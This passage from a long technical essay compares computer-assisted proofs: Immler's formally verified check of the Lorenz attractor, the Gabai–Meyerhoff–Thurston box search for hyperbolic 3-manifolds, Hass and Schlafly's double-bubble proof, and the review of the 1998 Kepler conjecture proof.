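2. It replaces the cone with the line segment that joins the tips of two arrows of length 1, one along each edge of the cone. The solver can handle only bounded sets, and a cone is infinite. The segment is enough because the derivative is linear and every arrow in the cone is a multiple of one that ends on the segment.
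3. It runs the solver until all trajectories have returned to the plane. The result is a list of sets that contain the landing points and the images of the arrows.
4. It cuts these sets along the edges of the rectangles that make up N, so that each piece lies in a single rectangle.
5. It looks up the entries in which, according to the entry under test, the trajectories land.
6. For each piece, it looks for one of these entries whose rectangle contains the piece and whose cone contains the arrows. The arrows must also be at least as long as two bounds require, namely the starting entry's bound for departures and the landing entry's bound for arrivals.

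The program accepts the entry if every piece passes. The length test is slightly stricter than necessary because it sets the required image length as if every arrow started with length 1, but arrows that end inside the segment are shorter. In a cone 10° wide, the middle arrow has length cos 5°, or about 0.996.

The formula for step 6 in both the article and the thesis compares the arrows with the starting entry's cone, although the theorem is about the landing entry's cone. This is most likely a misprint, because Immler states that every theorem in the article has a formal counterpart, and Isabelle would not have accepted a proof based on the wrong cone.

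Immler proved that if check-line-c1 accepts an entry, the entry's claims hold for every point of its rectangle outside Γ, the line of points that never return. The program accepted all 400 entries. Given one assumption about the flow near the origin, it follows that R sends N into itself, sends the cones into cones, and stretches arrows by at least the stated factors.

### Affine arithmetic

Tucker used plain intervals, which lose track of how quantities depend on one another. Immler used affine arithmetic, which writes each quantity as

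a₀ + a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + … + aₙεₙ,

where the a's are known numbers and each ε, called a noise symbol, stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. Quantities that share a symbol vary together. An x in [0, 2] becomes 1 + ε₁, so x − x is (1 + ε₁) − (1 + ε₁) = 0. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2].

Addition works term by term. Multiplication also produces products of noise symbols, and the program bounds all of these together and replaces them with one new symbol. For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], this gives

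(1/2 + ε₁/2)(1/2 − ε₁/2) = 1/4 − ε₁²/4, which becomes 1/4 + ε₂/4.

The upper bound is therefore 1/2, whereas interval arithmetic gave 1. With such bounds, the search that proved x(1 − x) < 0.3 would end with four leaves instead of eight.

Several quantities that share symbols can describe a tilted shape, which reduces the wrapping effect. For example, rotating the square of all points (ε₁, ε₂) by 45° gives exactly the points ((ε₁ − ε₂)/√2, (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2). Eight such rotations return the square to where it started, apart from rounding errors, whereas the upright squares in the earlier example became sixteen times as wide. Shapes described this way are called zonotopes. They are convex, have flat sides and are symmetric about their centre.

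Immler's solver gives rounding errors their own noise symbols. It stores each number as m × 2ᵉ, where m and e are integers of any size, and rounds explicitly to keep m short. It doesn't use the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which makes it considerably slower but means the processor's rounding mode can't affect the result. The growing number of noise symbols also slows it down, so it occasionally merges the small ones into a single symbol, which loses the dependencies they recorded.

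### Runge–Kutta steps

Tucker moved his rectangles with Euler's method, whose error in one step is proportional to the square of the step size. Immler used a two-stage Runge–Kutta method, whose error is proportional to the cube. He proved a formula for the error, which the solver evaluates at every step.

In the earlier example, x′ = −x, starting anywhere in [1, 1.2] and running for a time of 0.1, Euler's method with plain intervals gave an enclosure of width 0.24. Immler's solver also starts by finding a larger box that no trajectory leaves during the step, and [0.8, 1.2] is large enough. For this equation, the Runge–Kutta formula multiplies x by 1 − 0.1 + 0.1²/2 = 0.905, so the starting set 1.1 + 0.1ε₁ becomes 0.9955 + 0.0905ε₁, which is [0.905, 1.086]. The error is −0.1³x/6 for x in the larger box, so it lies between −0.0002 and −0.00013. Adding it gives [0.9048, 1.0859], which has width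 0.1811, compared with 0.1810 for the true set.

### Fewer planes, chosen by hand

Tucker's rectangles are always flat, because each step carries them from one plane to the next. Immler's zonotopes move freely through space, and the solver flattens them only at certain planes. At such a plane, it computes where the moving set crosses, covers the overlapping pieces with a box, and splits the box into smaller parts. Each flattening removes one dimension, which keeps the number of pieces down, but also enlarges the set slightly.

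Immler chose the planes by hand. For some starting rectangles they include x₃ = 30 and x₁ = ±5, ±1.5, ±1, ±0.75 and ±0.1. These planes don't appear in the correctness theorem, so a bad choice can slow the solver or make it fail, but can't make it prove something false.

In *A Verified Enclosure for the Lorenz Attractor (Rough Diamond)*, Immler (2015) had checked a trapping region without derivatives or cones. He used 14,816 squares of side 1/256 and ran the solver on 1,024 cores of a supercomputer with a limit of seven hours, or about 7,000 CPU hours. The 2018 solver does the same task in about 3 CPU hours.

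Immler attributes the improvement mostly to the new solver splitting sets less readily and flattening them at fewer planes. The 2015 version inserted planes automatically as it ran, even where they did little good, and each one enlarged the sets. Starting from 400 rectangles instead of 14,816 squares probably also helped, though Immler doesn't list it as a cause.

### What the full check cost

The check with derivatives and cones took 6 hours 33 minutes on 22 threads, using almost 132 hours of CPU time. It required more than forty times as much computation as checking the trapping region alone. One likely reason is that the solver tracks the derivative by adding the nine entries of a 3-by-3 matrix to the three coordinates, so it must solve an equation in twelve variables.

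For comparison, Immler recompiled Tucker's C++ program, which took 30 hours 24 minutes of CPU time. He warns that the algorithms and data structures are too different for a direct comparison, but considers a slowdown of less than a factor of five reasonable for a verified program. The two programs also ran on different hardware, Immler's on a 2.2 GHz server processor and Tucker's in a virtual machine on a 2.6 GHz Core i7. The tasks differed as well, since Tucker's program had to find the region and the cones, while Immler's only had to confirm a finished list.

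The formal proofs are in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection for Isabelle. Other runs of the full check there used much less CPU time. In *AFP*, a thread on the Isabelle developers' mailing list, Makarius (2024) quotes a log from November 2017 in which the check used 47 CPU hours on eight threads. Makarius also reran the check in February 2024.

| Computation | Elapsed time | CPU time |
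|---|---|---|
| Trapping region only, 2015 | limit of 7 h | about 7,000 h |
| Trapping region only, 2018 solver | not given | about 3 h |
| Full check, 22 threads | 6 h 33 min | 131 h 53 min |
| Full check, log of November 2017 | 8 h 9 min | 47 h 19 min |
| Full check, February 2024 | 11 h 29 min | 67 h 47 min |
| Tucker's program, recompiled | not given | 30 h 24 min |

None of these sources explains why the published run needed almost three times as much CPU time as the one in the 2017 log. If the smaller figure is typical, the verified check takes between one and a half and two times as much CPU time as Tucker's program.

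The Archive of Formal Proofs doesn't run the full check routinely. Immler switched it on in February 2024, explaining that it is better to check things formally (Immler, 2024, *AFP*). Makarius, who had thought of it as an untested extra, suggested marking such heavy proofs as "untested". Within days the developers switched it off again, after Makarius had stopped a test on another machine that was still running after 60 CPU hours. The archive's *Theory Lorenz_C1* now assumes the outcome of the check and omits the proof, with the comment "very very slow: about 50 CPU hours", so proving the full theorem requires restoring the missing line and running the check. The check of the trapping region alone, in *Theory Lorenz_C0*, is still active.

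### The assumption about the origin

Trajectories can take arbitrarily long to pass the origin, so Immler's solver, like Tucker's, stops at the top of a small cube and continues from its sides. Tucker used his normal form to analyse the passage through the cube. Immler didn't formalise that analysis, and replaced it with a statement he calls Assumption 14.

The assumption concerns trajectories that enter the cube through a thin strip of its top, where x₁ is between −0.1 and 0.1 and x₂ is within 0.00015 of zero. It is that they leave through one of two regions, where x₁ is either between 0.088 and 0.12 or between −0.12 and −0.088. It also includes ranges for the other coordinates and for the directions and lengths of the arrows. Immler derived these numbers from a proposition in Tucker's paper. The solver verifies that the trajectories enter through the strip and that their arrows are in the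 assumed range, so only the passage through the cube is assumed.

Proving the assumption would mean formalising more than 24 pages of Tucker's article, including a theory of power series in several variables and a proof that particular series converge. The two auxiliary programs behind Tucker's normal form essentially evaluate a long list of fixed arithmetic expressions, and Immler expects little trouble from them.

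A proof assistant doesn't check whether assumptions are true, and anything follows from a false one. Read literally, Assumption 14 as printed is false, because the strip contains the point (0, 0, 0.1), whose trajectory runs down the x₃ axis towards the origin and never reaches either exit region. Immler's theorems about R exclude such points, and the assumption presumably should too. The assumption appears as NF in the archive's formal theorem, so a reader who relies on that theorem should check that the definition of NF excludes them.

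### From growth factors to chaos

Immler's theorem gives a lower bound on the expansion in each return, but it doesn't state that the Lorenz equations have a strange attractor. Tucker had used expansion.cc to test that the products of these expansion factors are large enough. Because Immler had loosened some of Tucker's numbers, he had to repeat the test, and for the article he did so with an unverified program.

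*Theory Lorenz_Approximation*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains a test that returns "true" when Isabelle runs it. According to a comment there, this "should prove that the expansion estimates are sufficient". The cautious "should" is justified, because a program's result proves a fact about trajectories only when combined with a theorem about what the program computes.

The rest of the argument is ordinary mathematics, but nobody had formalised the theory behind it. Tucker's proof needs a stable foliation, a family of curves that fill the region and along which R contracts. Treating each curve as a point turns R into a map of a line, and the argument about segments that double in length applies to that map. A proof in Isabelle that such curves exist would need a theory of differentiable manifolds and some advanced theorems about dynamics on them.

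### Generated code

Immler used eval instead of passing the computation through Isabelle's kernel one logical step at a time, as Solovyev and Hales did for the Kepler inequalities. Eval translates Isabelle definitions into a Standard ML program, compiles and runs it, and accepts the answer as a theorem. Logicians call such a component an oracle, because the proof assistant accepts its answers without deriving them from the logical rules.

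This adds the translator, which nobody has verified, to the trusted code base. The result also depends on the compiler PolyML and on the routines for large whole numbers, which come from either PolyML or the library GMP. Immler points out that Isabelle itself runs on PolyML, so its users already trust that compiler. This is fair, but the argument doesn't apply to the translator. Nobody has to trust the replacement of real numbers by numbers of the form m × 2ᵉ, because Immler proved in Isabelle that the operations on these numbers are correct.

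Even so, the 2018 theorem is much stronger than his 2015 result. In 2015 he used eval for only 33 of the 14,816 squares. The evidence for the others was the output of a solver that he had exported from Isabelle and run on the supercomputer.

### How much code and proof it took

Immler gives slightly different line counts in the article and in the thesis:

| Part | Article | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
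| Generated solver, in Standard ML | 13,200 | 12,000 |
| Proofs about flows and return maps | 12,000–16,500 | 13,000 |
| Proofs about affine arithmetic | 8,500 | 12,000 |
| Proofs about intersections with planes | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Proofs linking abstract sets to data structures | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Proofs about the solver's main algorithms | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Definitions and proofs specific to Lorenz | 3,000 | 3,000 |

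The generated solver is about as long as RODES and its interval library, which together have 12,652 lines. The proofs come to between 43,500 and 51,000 lines, but the kernel checks them, so a reader doesn't have to. The reader must still check that the definitions in the final theorem express the right equations, return map, cones and assumption. Less than a tenth of the proof text is specific to the Lorenz equations, so most of it can be reused for other differential equations.

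### Work since 2018

Nobody appears to have closed any of the three gaps by October 2026. The archive's theorem still depends on NF. There is also no sign that anyone has run the computation with a verified translator, although Immler mentioned in 2018 that others were developing one for CakeML, a verified implementation of ML.

The formalisation of manifolds has made the most progress. When Immler wrote his thesis, he knew of only one, in the proof assistant Mizar. Mathlib, the main library of the proof assistant Lean, now includes differentiable manifolds, and *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (2026) adds the solution curves and flows of differential equations on them. A formal proof of Tucker's last step would need theory of this kind as well as the theorems on stable foliations. Someone would also have to carry Immler's numerical results over to Lean or rebuild the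 theory in Isabelle.

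## Hyperbolic three-manifolds and double bubbles

Tucker's program found the trapping region and proved it in the same run, and Immler checked the result separately only later. In *Homotopy hyperbolic 3-manifolds are hyperbolic*, Gabai, Meyerhoff and Thurston (2003) separated finding the proof from checking it from the start. Their proof, which a 1996 preprint of the same title describes in detail, divides a six-dimensional region into about 930 million boxes. Finding reasons to discard all the boxes took months of computing, and a separate program checks those reasons.

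### The theorem and the tube

A closed hyperbolic 3-manifold is a three-dimensional space of finite size, without edges, in which every small region has the geometry of hyperbolic space. In that geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. Two spaces are homeomorphic if there is a continuous map from one to the other with a continuous inverse. Homotopy equivalence is looser and also allows maps that crush or fold parts of a space.

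The theorem's main statement is that if a closed 3-manifold in which every sphere bounds a ball is homotopy equivalent to a hyperbolic one, the two are homeomorphic. Mostow's older theorem gives this conclusion only if both manifolds are already known to be hyperbolic.

Gabai had proved the theorem under a technical condition. *A survey on mapping class groups of 3-manifolds* (2026) explains that the condition holds if some closed geodesic has a wide enough tube around it. A closed geodesic is a loop that follows a shortest path between any two nearby points on it. The tube consists of all points within a certain distance of the loop, and it must not run into itself. A radius of (ln 3)/2, about 0.549, is enough.

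Gabai's argument uses a family of curves that separate the geodesic from its copies in hyperbolic space. If the tube is wider than (ln 3)/2, each curve takes up less than 120° as seen from the geodesic, so no three can together surround it. The remaining task was to show that the shortest geodesic in every closed hyperbolic 3-manifold has such a tube, and to deal with any exceptions.

### Six numbers describe a possible exception

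Unrolling the manifold into hyperbolic space turns the shortest geodesic into infinitely many lines, one of which we call B. The motion f slides space along B by the length of the geodesic, possibly with a twist, and a motion w carries B to the nearest of the other lines. The tube around the geodesic can grow until its radius is half the distance between B and that line, so a manifold can be an exception only if that distance is at most ln 3.

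Three complex numbers describe f and w, which makes six real numbers:

- L = l + it, where l is the length of the geodesic and t is the twist
- D = d + ib, where d is the distance from B to the nearest line and b is the angle between them
- R = r + ia, where r is how far w shifts B along itself and a is the twist that goes with the shift

The proof only has to check a bounded range of values. A geodesic shorter than 0.0979 always has a wide enough tube, and so does a shortest geodesic longer than 1.29. The distance d is at most ln 3, and suitable choices of w keep r between 0 and l/2.

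The proof for short geodesics is itself a small covering proof that one can check with a calculator. It requires, for every angle y between 0 and π, a whole number n with

cosh(0.0979n) − cos(ny) < 0.3397.

Gabai and colleagues cover [0, π] with eleven overlapping intervals and give, for each interval, a single n that works throughout it. For example, n = 1 works on [0, 0.843] and n = 7 works on [0.835, 0.960]. The main computation has the same form, but it has six variables instead of one, and most boxes are assigned a product of motions instead of a whole number.

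Before cutting the region into boxes, they replace L, D and R with their exponentials, L′, D′ and R′. They can then compute every quantity they need using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. The IEEE 754 standard for computer arithmetic specifies how a machine must round the result of each of these operations.

### Reasons for discarding a box

A word is a product of the motions f and w and their inverses, which Gabai and colleagues write as F and W. For example, fwF is the product of f, w and the inverse of f. If some word moves space by a shorter distance than f does, then f doesn't belong to the shortest geodesic, and the six numbers can't describe an exception. If the same word works for every point in a box, it is called a killer word for that box.

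The checker accepts nine kinds of reason:

| Code | What holds on the whole box | Why the box can go |
|---|---|---|
| s | \|L′\| < 1.10274 | the geodesic is so short that its tube is wide enough |
| l | \|L′\| > 3.63201 | the shortest geodesic is so long that its tube is wide enough |
| n | \|D′\| < 1 | the distance d would be negative |
| f | \|D′\| > 3 | the nearest line is more than ln 3 away |
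| w | \|R′\|² > \|L′\| | r is more than l/2, so another choice of w gives a smaller shift |
| W | \|R′\| < 1 | r is negative, and replacing w with its inverse makes it positive |
| L, with a word | the word moves space less than f does, and is not the identity | f does not belong to the shortest geodesic |
| O, with a word | the word carries B closer than w does, and does not carry B to itself | w does not lead to the nearest line |
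| 2, with a word | as for L, but the word consists of powers of f followed by powers of w | as for L; a word of this form can't be the identity |

The first six only show that a box lies outside the region of interest. They are needed because the search starts from a larger box that is easy to divide.

The identity needs its own test because some words in a real manifold leave every point where it is. Such a word moves points a distance of 0, which is less than l, but doesn't contradict the choice of f. Without the test, the program could discard a box that contains an exception.

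### How the files record the reasons

The sides of the starting box have lengths in the ratio 2^(5/6) : 2^(4/6) : 2^(3/6) : 2^(2/6) : 2^(1/6) : 1. Halving the longest side makes it the shortest and keeps the proportions the same, so cutting along the six variables in turn always cuts the longest side. Because the order is fixed, the files don't have to record which variable the program cut.

The record of a split tree is a list of whole numbers. A zero means "halve this box and go to the lower half". A positive number n means "discard this box for the reason on line n of a shared list", after which the checker moves to the next box. The number −1 means "leave this box out". One small part of the proof reads

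0, 0, 0, 1929, 12304, 0, 0, 7, 0, 1965, 0, 1929, 1929, 1996, −1

In the notation used earlier for x(1 − x), this tree is SSSLLSSLSLSLLLL. The only addition is a reason at each leaf. The number 12304 means that the list of reasons has at least that many lines, and a great many boxes can share one line.

Reason 1929 appears twice in a row because it failed on the undivided box but worked on each half. Its word is FwFWFWfWFWFwFwfww, and the checker has to show that a ratio comparing the word's length with that of f stays below 1. On the undivided box, the bound was 1.0002. After the program halved the range of the imaginary part of R′, the bounds on the two halves were 0.9968 and 0.9990.

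A box that one file leaves out has to be covered by another file, unless it is one of the exceptions. The checker lists the boxes each run left out, and someone has to match these lists with the other runs. Also outside the program, Gabai and colleagues first cut the starting box into 64 pieces, then drop 32 of them because taking the mirror image of a manifold changes the sign of the twist t. So no box can go missing within a file, but the covering is complete only if all the files are present.

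### Searching and checking

Finding the reasons took roughly 1,500 days of processor time, on 15 to 20 workstations over three to four months. The hard part was finding the words. Most of the region needs only words with fewer than seven letters, but a few places need words of 35 letters. There are more than 70,000 words of ten letters and 4 × 3²⁹ words of thirty, so trying them all was infeasible.

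Gabai and colleagues found the words with hints from several sources, including data from Jeff Weeks's program SnapPea and a program that Robert Riley adapted for them. They write that the list of words and reasons "was generated in an artistic rather than systematic mathematical way". The checker, verify, tests every word, so this doesn't weaken the proof, and the programs that helped to find the words are not part of the trusted code base.

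For x(1 − x), settling a leaf and checking it took the same calculation. Here, the search may try many words on a box before finding one that works, but the checker evaluates only that word.

### Bounding a word on a whole box

To evaluate a word, `verify` multiplies 2-by-2 matrices, one for each letter. To limit the dependency problem, Gabai and colleagues approximate each matrix entry by a linear function of the three complex variables and add a bound on the error. The result, which they call an AffApprox, consists of four complex numbers (a constant and three coefficients) and one real number for the error.

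This closely resembles Immler's affine arithmetic, except that an AffApprox never gets longer, because everything that isn't linear goes into its single error term. For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the multiplication rule gives the constant 1/4, no linear part and an error of at most 1/4, so the upper bound is 1/2, the same as with Immler's method.

In the failed bound for reason 1929, the constant had absolute value 0.98254, the three coefficients together contributed 0.01487, and the error term contributed 0.00278. The total, 1.00019, is just too large.

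### Rounding errors worked out by hand

Most rigorous programs would calculate all these numbers with intervals and outward rounding. Gabai and colleagues judged this too slow for so many boxes. Their program uses the processor's ordinary rounding, to the nearest storable number, and adds an allowance for rounding to the error term.

Let EPS be 2⁻⁵², the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the usual double format. Write ⊕ and ⊗ for addition and multiplication as the machine performs them, with rounding. The IEEE standard requires the machine to return the storable number nearest to the true result, so

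|(a + b) − (a ⊕ b)| ≤ (EPS/2) |a ⊕ b|.

Now take two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, whose parts the machine stores exactly. It computes p = a ⊕ c and q = b ⊕ d. The error in each part is at most EPS/2 times the size of the computed part, so the true sum is within

(EPS/2)(|p| + |q|)

of p + qi. The program has to compute this allowance too, and the addition of |p| and |q| might round down. A short lemma takes care of this: for any two storable numbers u and v,

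|u + v| ≤ (1 + EPS) ⊗ |u ⊕ v|.

To see why, suppose that u + v is positive and larger than the right-hand side. The right-hand side is a storable number larger than u ⊕ v, so it would lie closer to the true sum than u ⊕ v does. But the standard requires u ⊕ v to be the nearest storable number, so this can't happen. The program therefore records the error as

(EPS/2) ⊗ ((1 + EPS) ⊗ (|p| ⊕ |q|)).

Because EPS/2 is a power of two, multiplying by it adds no further error unless the result underflows, meaning it is too close to zero for the machine to store with full precision. The whole analysis fails if that happens, so the programs have the computer report any underflow.

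On the three-decimal machine from the first section, switching the rounding mode to round outward gave an upper bound of 0.301. A program that works like verify would instead keep the nearest value, 0.300, add an allowance of 0.0005, and conclude that the product is at most 0.3005. With either bound, the false claim that the product is at most 0.3 fails the test.

An interval library like Tucker's handles the rounding, so the programmer needs no new mathematics for each formula. An AffApprox saves time by combining all the rounding errors in its four complex numbers into one error term, but someone has to derive a separate bound for every operation. Gabai and colleagues prove 14 such bounds for complex numbers and then another set for the AffApprox.

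A reader has to check these derivations and confirm that the code uses the same formulas. If a constant in a formula is too small, the program can accept a false bound without warning. The constants also depend on every operation returning the nearest double, so the guarantee may not hold with a compiler or processor that rounds differently. One function the program uses, which computes √(a² + b²), is not part of the IEEE standard, and Gabai and colleagues rely on the documentation for its accuracy.

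Rounding also affects the boxes. Their side lengths involve irrational numbers such as 2^(1/6), so the machine can't store the centre of a box exactly. The program enlarges each box slightly so that it contains the true one. Otherwise there could be narrow gaps between neighbouring boxes.

### The seven boxes that remain

The search could not rule out 11 boxes, which combine into seven. Further splitting might not have helped. If a manifold has a shortest geodesic with a narrow tube, its six numbers describe a true exception, and a box that contains them cannot be ruled out, however small it is. For a similar reason, branch-and-bound could not prove that x(1 − x) is at most 1/4.

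These boxes are tiny. In the first one, X₀, the imaginary part of R′ lies within 2⁻¹⁴ of zero. Reaching this size takes at least 17 halvings along each of the six variables, or 102 in total. A uniform grid that fine would have about 5 × 10³⁰ boxes.

For six of the seven boxes, Gabai and colleagues use a weaker condition that is still enough for Gabai's argument. Unlike the tube's radius, this condition also depends on the angle between B and the nearest line. A second checker, a variation of verify called fudging, confirms that only X₀ could violate the condition. Finding the data for this check took about two days of processor time.

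Algebra settles X₀. Two words of ten letters are shorter than f throughout this box. In a real manifold f is the shortest motion apart from the identity, so both words must be the identity. This gives equations with only one solution in the box: R = 0 and L = D, with e^D a root of

1 + 2d + 6d² + 2d³ + d⁴.

The solution belongs to Vol3, the third smallest known closed hyperbolic 3-manifold when the preprint appeared. Its shortest geodesic has a narrow tube, but a separate argument, which also uses fudging, shows that it still satisfies Gabai's original condition.

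The computation also helped improve the lower bound for the volume of a closed hyperbolic 3-manifold. The best published bound had been 0.001, and the new information about tubes, combined with a formula by Gehring and Martin, raised it to 0.166.

### Who checked the programs

Gabai and colleagues printed both programs in appendices to the preprint, made the data files available, and encouraged readers to write their own verification programs. The preprint doesn't name anyone outside the group who had done so. Readers can download the code for the published article.

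With the files, an independent check is much easier than repeating the search. A new checker could read the same lists and use ordinary interval arithmetic instead of the rules derived by hand. If its bounds were slightly looser, some boxes would fail and need further splitting, but the same words would often still work on the smaller pieces.

Gabai and Meyerhoff continued this research with Andrew Yarmola and others in *Hyperbolic 3-manifolds of low cusp volume* (2021), as did Thurston in his doctoral thesis, *Enumerating small hyperbolic 3-manifolds* (2023). Other software in the field does use intervals. SnapPy, a program for studying hyperbolic 3-manifolds, certifies its results with the complex interval types of the mathematics system Sage, according to its documentation page *Verified computations*. An earlier program, HIKMOT, pioneered interval methods for hyperbolic manifolds, according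 to the same page. Speed matters less here because SnapPy can certify one manifold at a time and doesn't have to process 930 million boxes.

### Double bubbles

When two soap bubbles of equal size touch, they form a double bubble, which consists of two pieces of round spheres with a flat disc between them, all meeting at 120°. Hass and Schlafly (2000), in *Double bubbles minimize*, proved that no surface encloses the same two equal volumes with less area. If each volume is v, the area a of any enclosing surface satisfies a³ ≥ 243πv², with equality only for the double bubble.

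Most of the work was reducing the problem to one a computer could search. Frederick Almgren had proved that a surface of least area exists, and Jean Taylor had proved that its pieces can meet only in the ways seen in real soap films. Other mathematicians then showed that the surface must be symmetric around an axis, so a curve in a half-plane determines it. For equal volumes, Michael Hutchings ruled out every shape except the double bubble and a family called torus bubbles, in which one region forms a ring around the other.

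An angle and a mean curvature, which measures how strongly a surface bends, determine a torus bubble, so all the candidates fit into a rectangle. Hass and Schlafly cut this rectangle into 15,016 smaller ones and ruled out each with rigorous bounds, which required 51,256 numerical integrals.

They used interval arithmetic, and every operation conformed to the IEEE standard. With so few boxes, they had less reason than Gabai and colleagues to look for a faster method. Much of the difference in the number of boxes comes from having two variables instead of six.

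Hutchings, Morgan and colleagues later proved the result for any two volumes without a computer, in *Proof of the Double Bubble Conjecture*. They showed that bubbles of any other shape are unstable, as earlier computer experiments by Hutchings and John Sullivan had suggested. Accepting the theorem therefore no longer requires trusting Hass and Schlafly's code. The new proof doesn't show that the code was free of errors, since a program with a faulty bound can still reach a true conclusion.

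## The 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture and its referees

Hass and Schlafly's computation had two variables and 15,016 rectangles. The proof that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in August 1998 needs about a thousand inequalities in up to six variables, as well as two other kinds of computation. Twelve referees spent years checking it and stopped before they had finished.

### The conjecture and the four parts of its proof

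The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74.05 per cent. The usual pile of cannonballs reaches this density, as Kepler asserted in 1611. Infinitely many other packings also reach it by stacking the same flat layers in a different order.

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so a computer can't search through all packings directly. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth proposed giving each ball a region that depends only on nearby balls, and proving that no ball fills too much of its region. The obvious choice of region, the Voronoi cell, doesn't work. It contains the points closer to that ball's centre than to any other ball's centre. Twelve balls can surround a thirteenth so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball then fills 75.5 per cent of the cell, which is more than the conjectured maximum density.

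Hales and Ferguson therefore combined Voronoi cells with tetrahedra whose corners are ball centres, and let neighbouring balls share volume. Jeffrey Lagarias, who edited *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011), notes that they needed 49 pages to define the regions and how to score them. Even the proof that these regions fit together properly is difficult to check, according to *Dense sphere packings* (2015), a review of Hales's later book.

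The proof has four parts:

- About 300 pages of text reduce the conjecture to a statement about one ball and its neighbours, and describe each arrangement of neighbours by a planar graph.
- A Java program lists the graphs that a counterexample could have. There are 5,128 graphs on its list.
- About 100,000 linear programs, which maximise a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, show that none of these graphs belongs to a real counterexample.
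- About a thousand nonlinear inequalities supply geometric bounds that the rest of the proof relies on. Hales and Ferguson proved them by interval branch-and-bound.

### One of the inequalities

The number six comes from the tetrahedron, whose six edge lengths determine its shape. If the balls have radius 1 and their centres are the corners, every edge is at least 2 long. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which all six edge lengths are between 2 and 2.51.

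Let V be the volume of the tetrahedron and Ω₁, …, Ω₄ the solid angles at its corners, where a solid angle is the area that the corner cuts out of a sphere of radius 1. The four balls fill (Ω₁ + Ω₂ + Ω₃ + Ω₄)/3 of the tetrahedron's volume. Define

γ = (Ω₁ + Ω₂ + Ω₃ + Ω₄)/3 − δV,

where δ ≈ 0.7209 is the density of balls in a regular octahedron. The inequality is

γ ≤ 4 arctan(√2/5) − π/3 ≈ 0.0554 for all six edges in [2, 2.51].

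The constant on the right, which Hales calls pt, is the value of γ when every edge is 2. So by this measure, no tetrahedron in the domain is better than the one whose corners are the centers of four balls that all touch one another.

The program needs γ as a formula in the edge lengths y₁, …, y₆. The volume is √Δ/12, where Δ is a polynomial in the squares of the edges. The solid angle at the corner where y₁, y₂ and y₃ meet is 2 arctan(6V/a), with

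a = y₁y₂y₃ + ½(y₁²y₂ + y₁y₂² + y₁²y₃ + y₁y₃² + y₂²y₃ + y₂y₃² − y₁y₄² − y₂y₅² − y₃y₆²).

Here y₁ appears in six terms, so the dependency problem is severe. Over the whole domain, interval arithmetic bounds a between 8.2 and 51.3, while its true range is about 13.1 to 48.2. The program then has to combine four such expressions with the volume.

### How the 1998 code worked

Hales and Ferguson used derivatives to get tighter bounds. Take a box with centre c whose sides have half-widths w₁, …, wₙ. Let fᵢ(c) be the partial derivatives at the centre, and let Mᵢⱼ bound the size of the second derivatives on the whole box. Then everywhere on the box

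f(x) ≤ f(c) + Σ |fᵢ(c)| wᵢ + ½ Σ Mᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ.

For x(1 − x) on [1/4, 1/2], the three terms of the Taylor bound are 15/64, 1/32 and 1/64, which add up to 0.28125. This proves the bound 0.3 without splitting the box, whereas plain interval arithmetic gave 0.375 and required a split. Before the main search, the code ran dozens of preparatory calculations to bound second derivatives on fixed domains. When the Taylor bound was still too weak, the code split the box.

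The code also checked whether the function only rises or only falls in some variable. If a partial derivative has the same sign on the whole box, the maximum lies on one face, so one variable can be eliminated. For x(1 − x), the derivative 1 − 2x is never negative on [0, 1/2], so the maximum there is the value at 1/2, exactly 1/4. By symmetry, the maximum on [1/2, 1] is also 1/4. This proves that the function is at most 1/4 on [0, 1], which the plain search could never do.

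The inequality for γ has the same difficulty at the corner where all edges are 2, because γ equals pt there. Scaling up the tetrahedron leaves its solid angles unchanged but increases its volume, so γ falls. By symmetry, all six partial derivatives at the corner are equal, and each is about −0.17. Interval arithmetic can show that all six stay negative on a small enough box at the corner, so the maximum on that box is at the corner, where algebra gives the value pt.

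Some inequalities require only that at least one of several functions be negative at each point, as Hales explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The program can verify such an inequality on a box by showing that one of the functions is negative throughout the box, and it can use a different function on the next box. Gabai and colleagues similarly choose a killer word for each box.

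The 1998 code controls rounding by switching the processor between rounding up and rounding down. It does this at least 400 times, and each switch affects all later operations, even in other parts of the program, until the next switch. Omitting one switch can be enough to produce a false bound. If the three-decimal machine from the first section were still set to round down, it would turn 0.30004 into 0.300 and accept the false claim. Hales and colleagues add that compilers, libraries and even processors are notorious for departing from the IEEE standard.

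The main safeguard was a second program. Hales wrote his interval code in C++, Ferguson wrote his own in C, and they compared results to find bugs. Hales recalls in *An overview of the Kepler conjecture* that Ferguson also returned to Ann Arbor for the last three months of the project to verify many of the inequalities. Comparing results would probably have exposed a missing switch in one program, but it would not have exposed a misprinted inequality that both men had started from.

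### What the referees did

Most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The referees checked selected assertions in detail and did some computer experiments. According to the foreword to the 2006 publication, every assertion they tested was essentially correct, and they became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. The foreword also says that the many inequalities, which have little internal structure, and the complicated proof tree make it "hard for humans to check every step reliably".

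The referees did not check the programs in the same way. Hales and colleagues write that the referees only glanced at the Java program for the graphs, which has more than 2,000 lines. Hales recalls that they eventually quit from exhaustion.

The *Annals of Mathematics* published an abridged proof in 2005. The full version appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. In the 2017 journal version of their paper on the formal proof, Hales and colleagues blame the delay on the difficulty of verifying a complex computer proof. They also quote Lagarias, whose account of the review closely matches the foreword. The proof appeared without complete certification from the referees. The *Annals* also adopted a policy that the computer part of a proof "may not be checked line-by-line", and that reviewers would instead examine how the authors had guarded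 against errors.

Lagarias reports that during the review, Hales and Ferguson revised the six preprints extensively and slightly modified the central inequality about density. He adds that a survey he published in that period influenced the final version.

### The old code and McLaughlin's new version

The size of the programs explains much of the referees' trouble. Hales's part has more than 50,000 lines of code in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages. Ferguson's has 137,000 lines of C, although many are duplicates. By comparison, the 1997 computer proof of the four-colour theorem has fewer than 3,000 lines.

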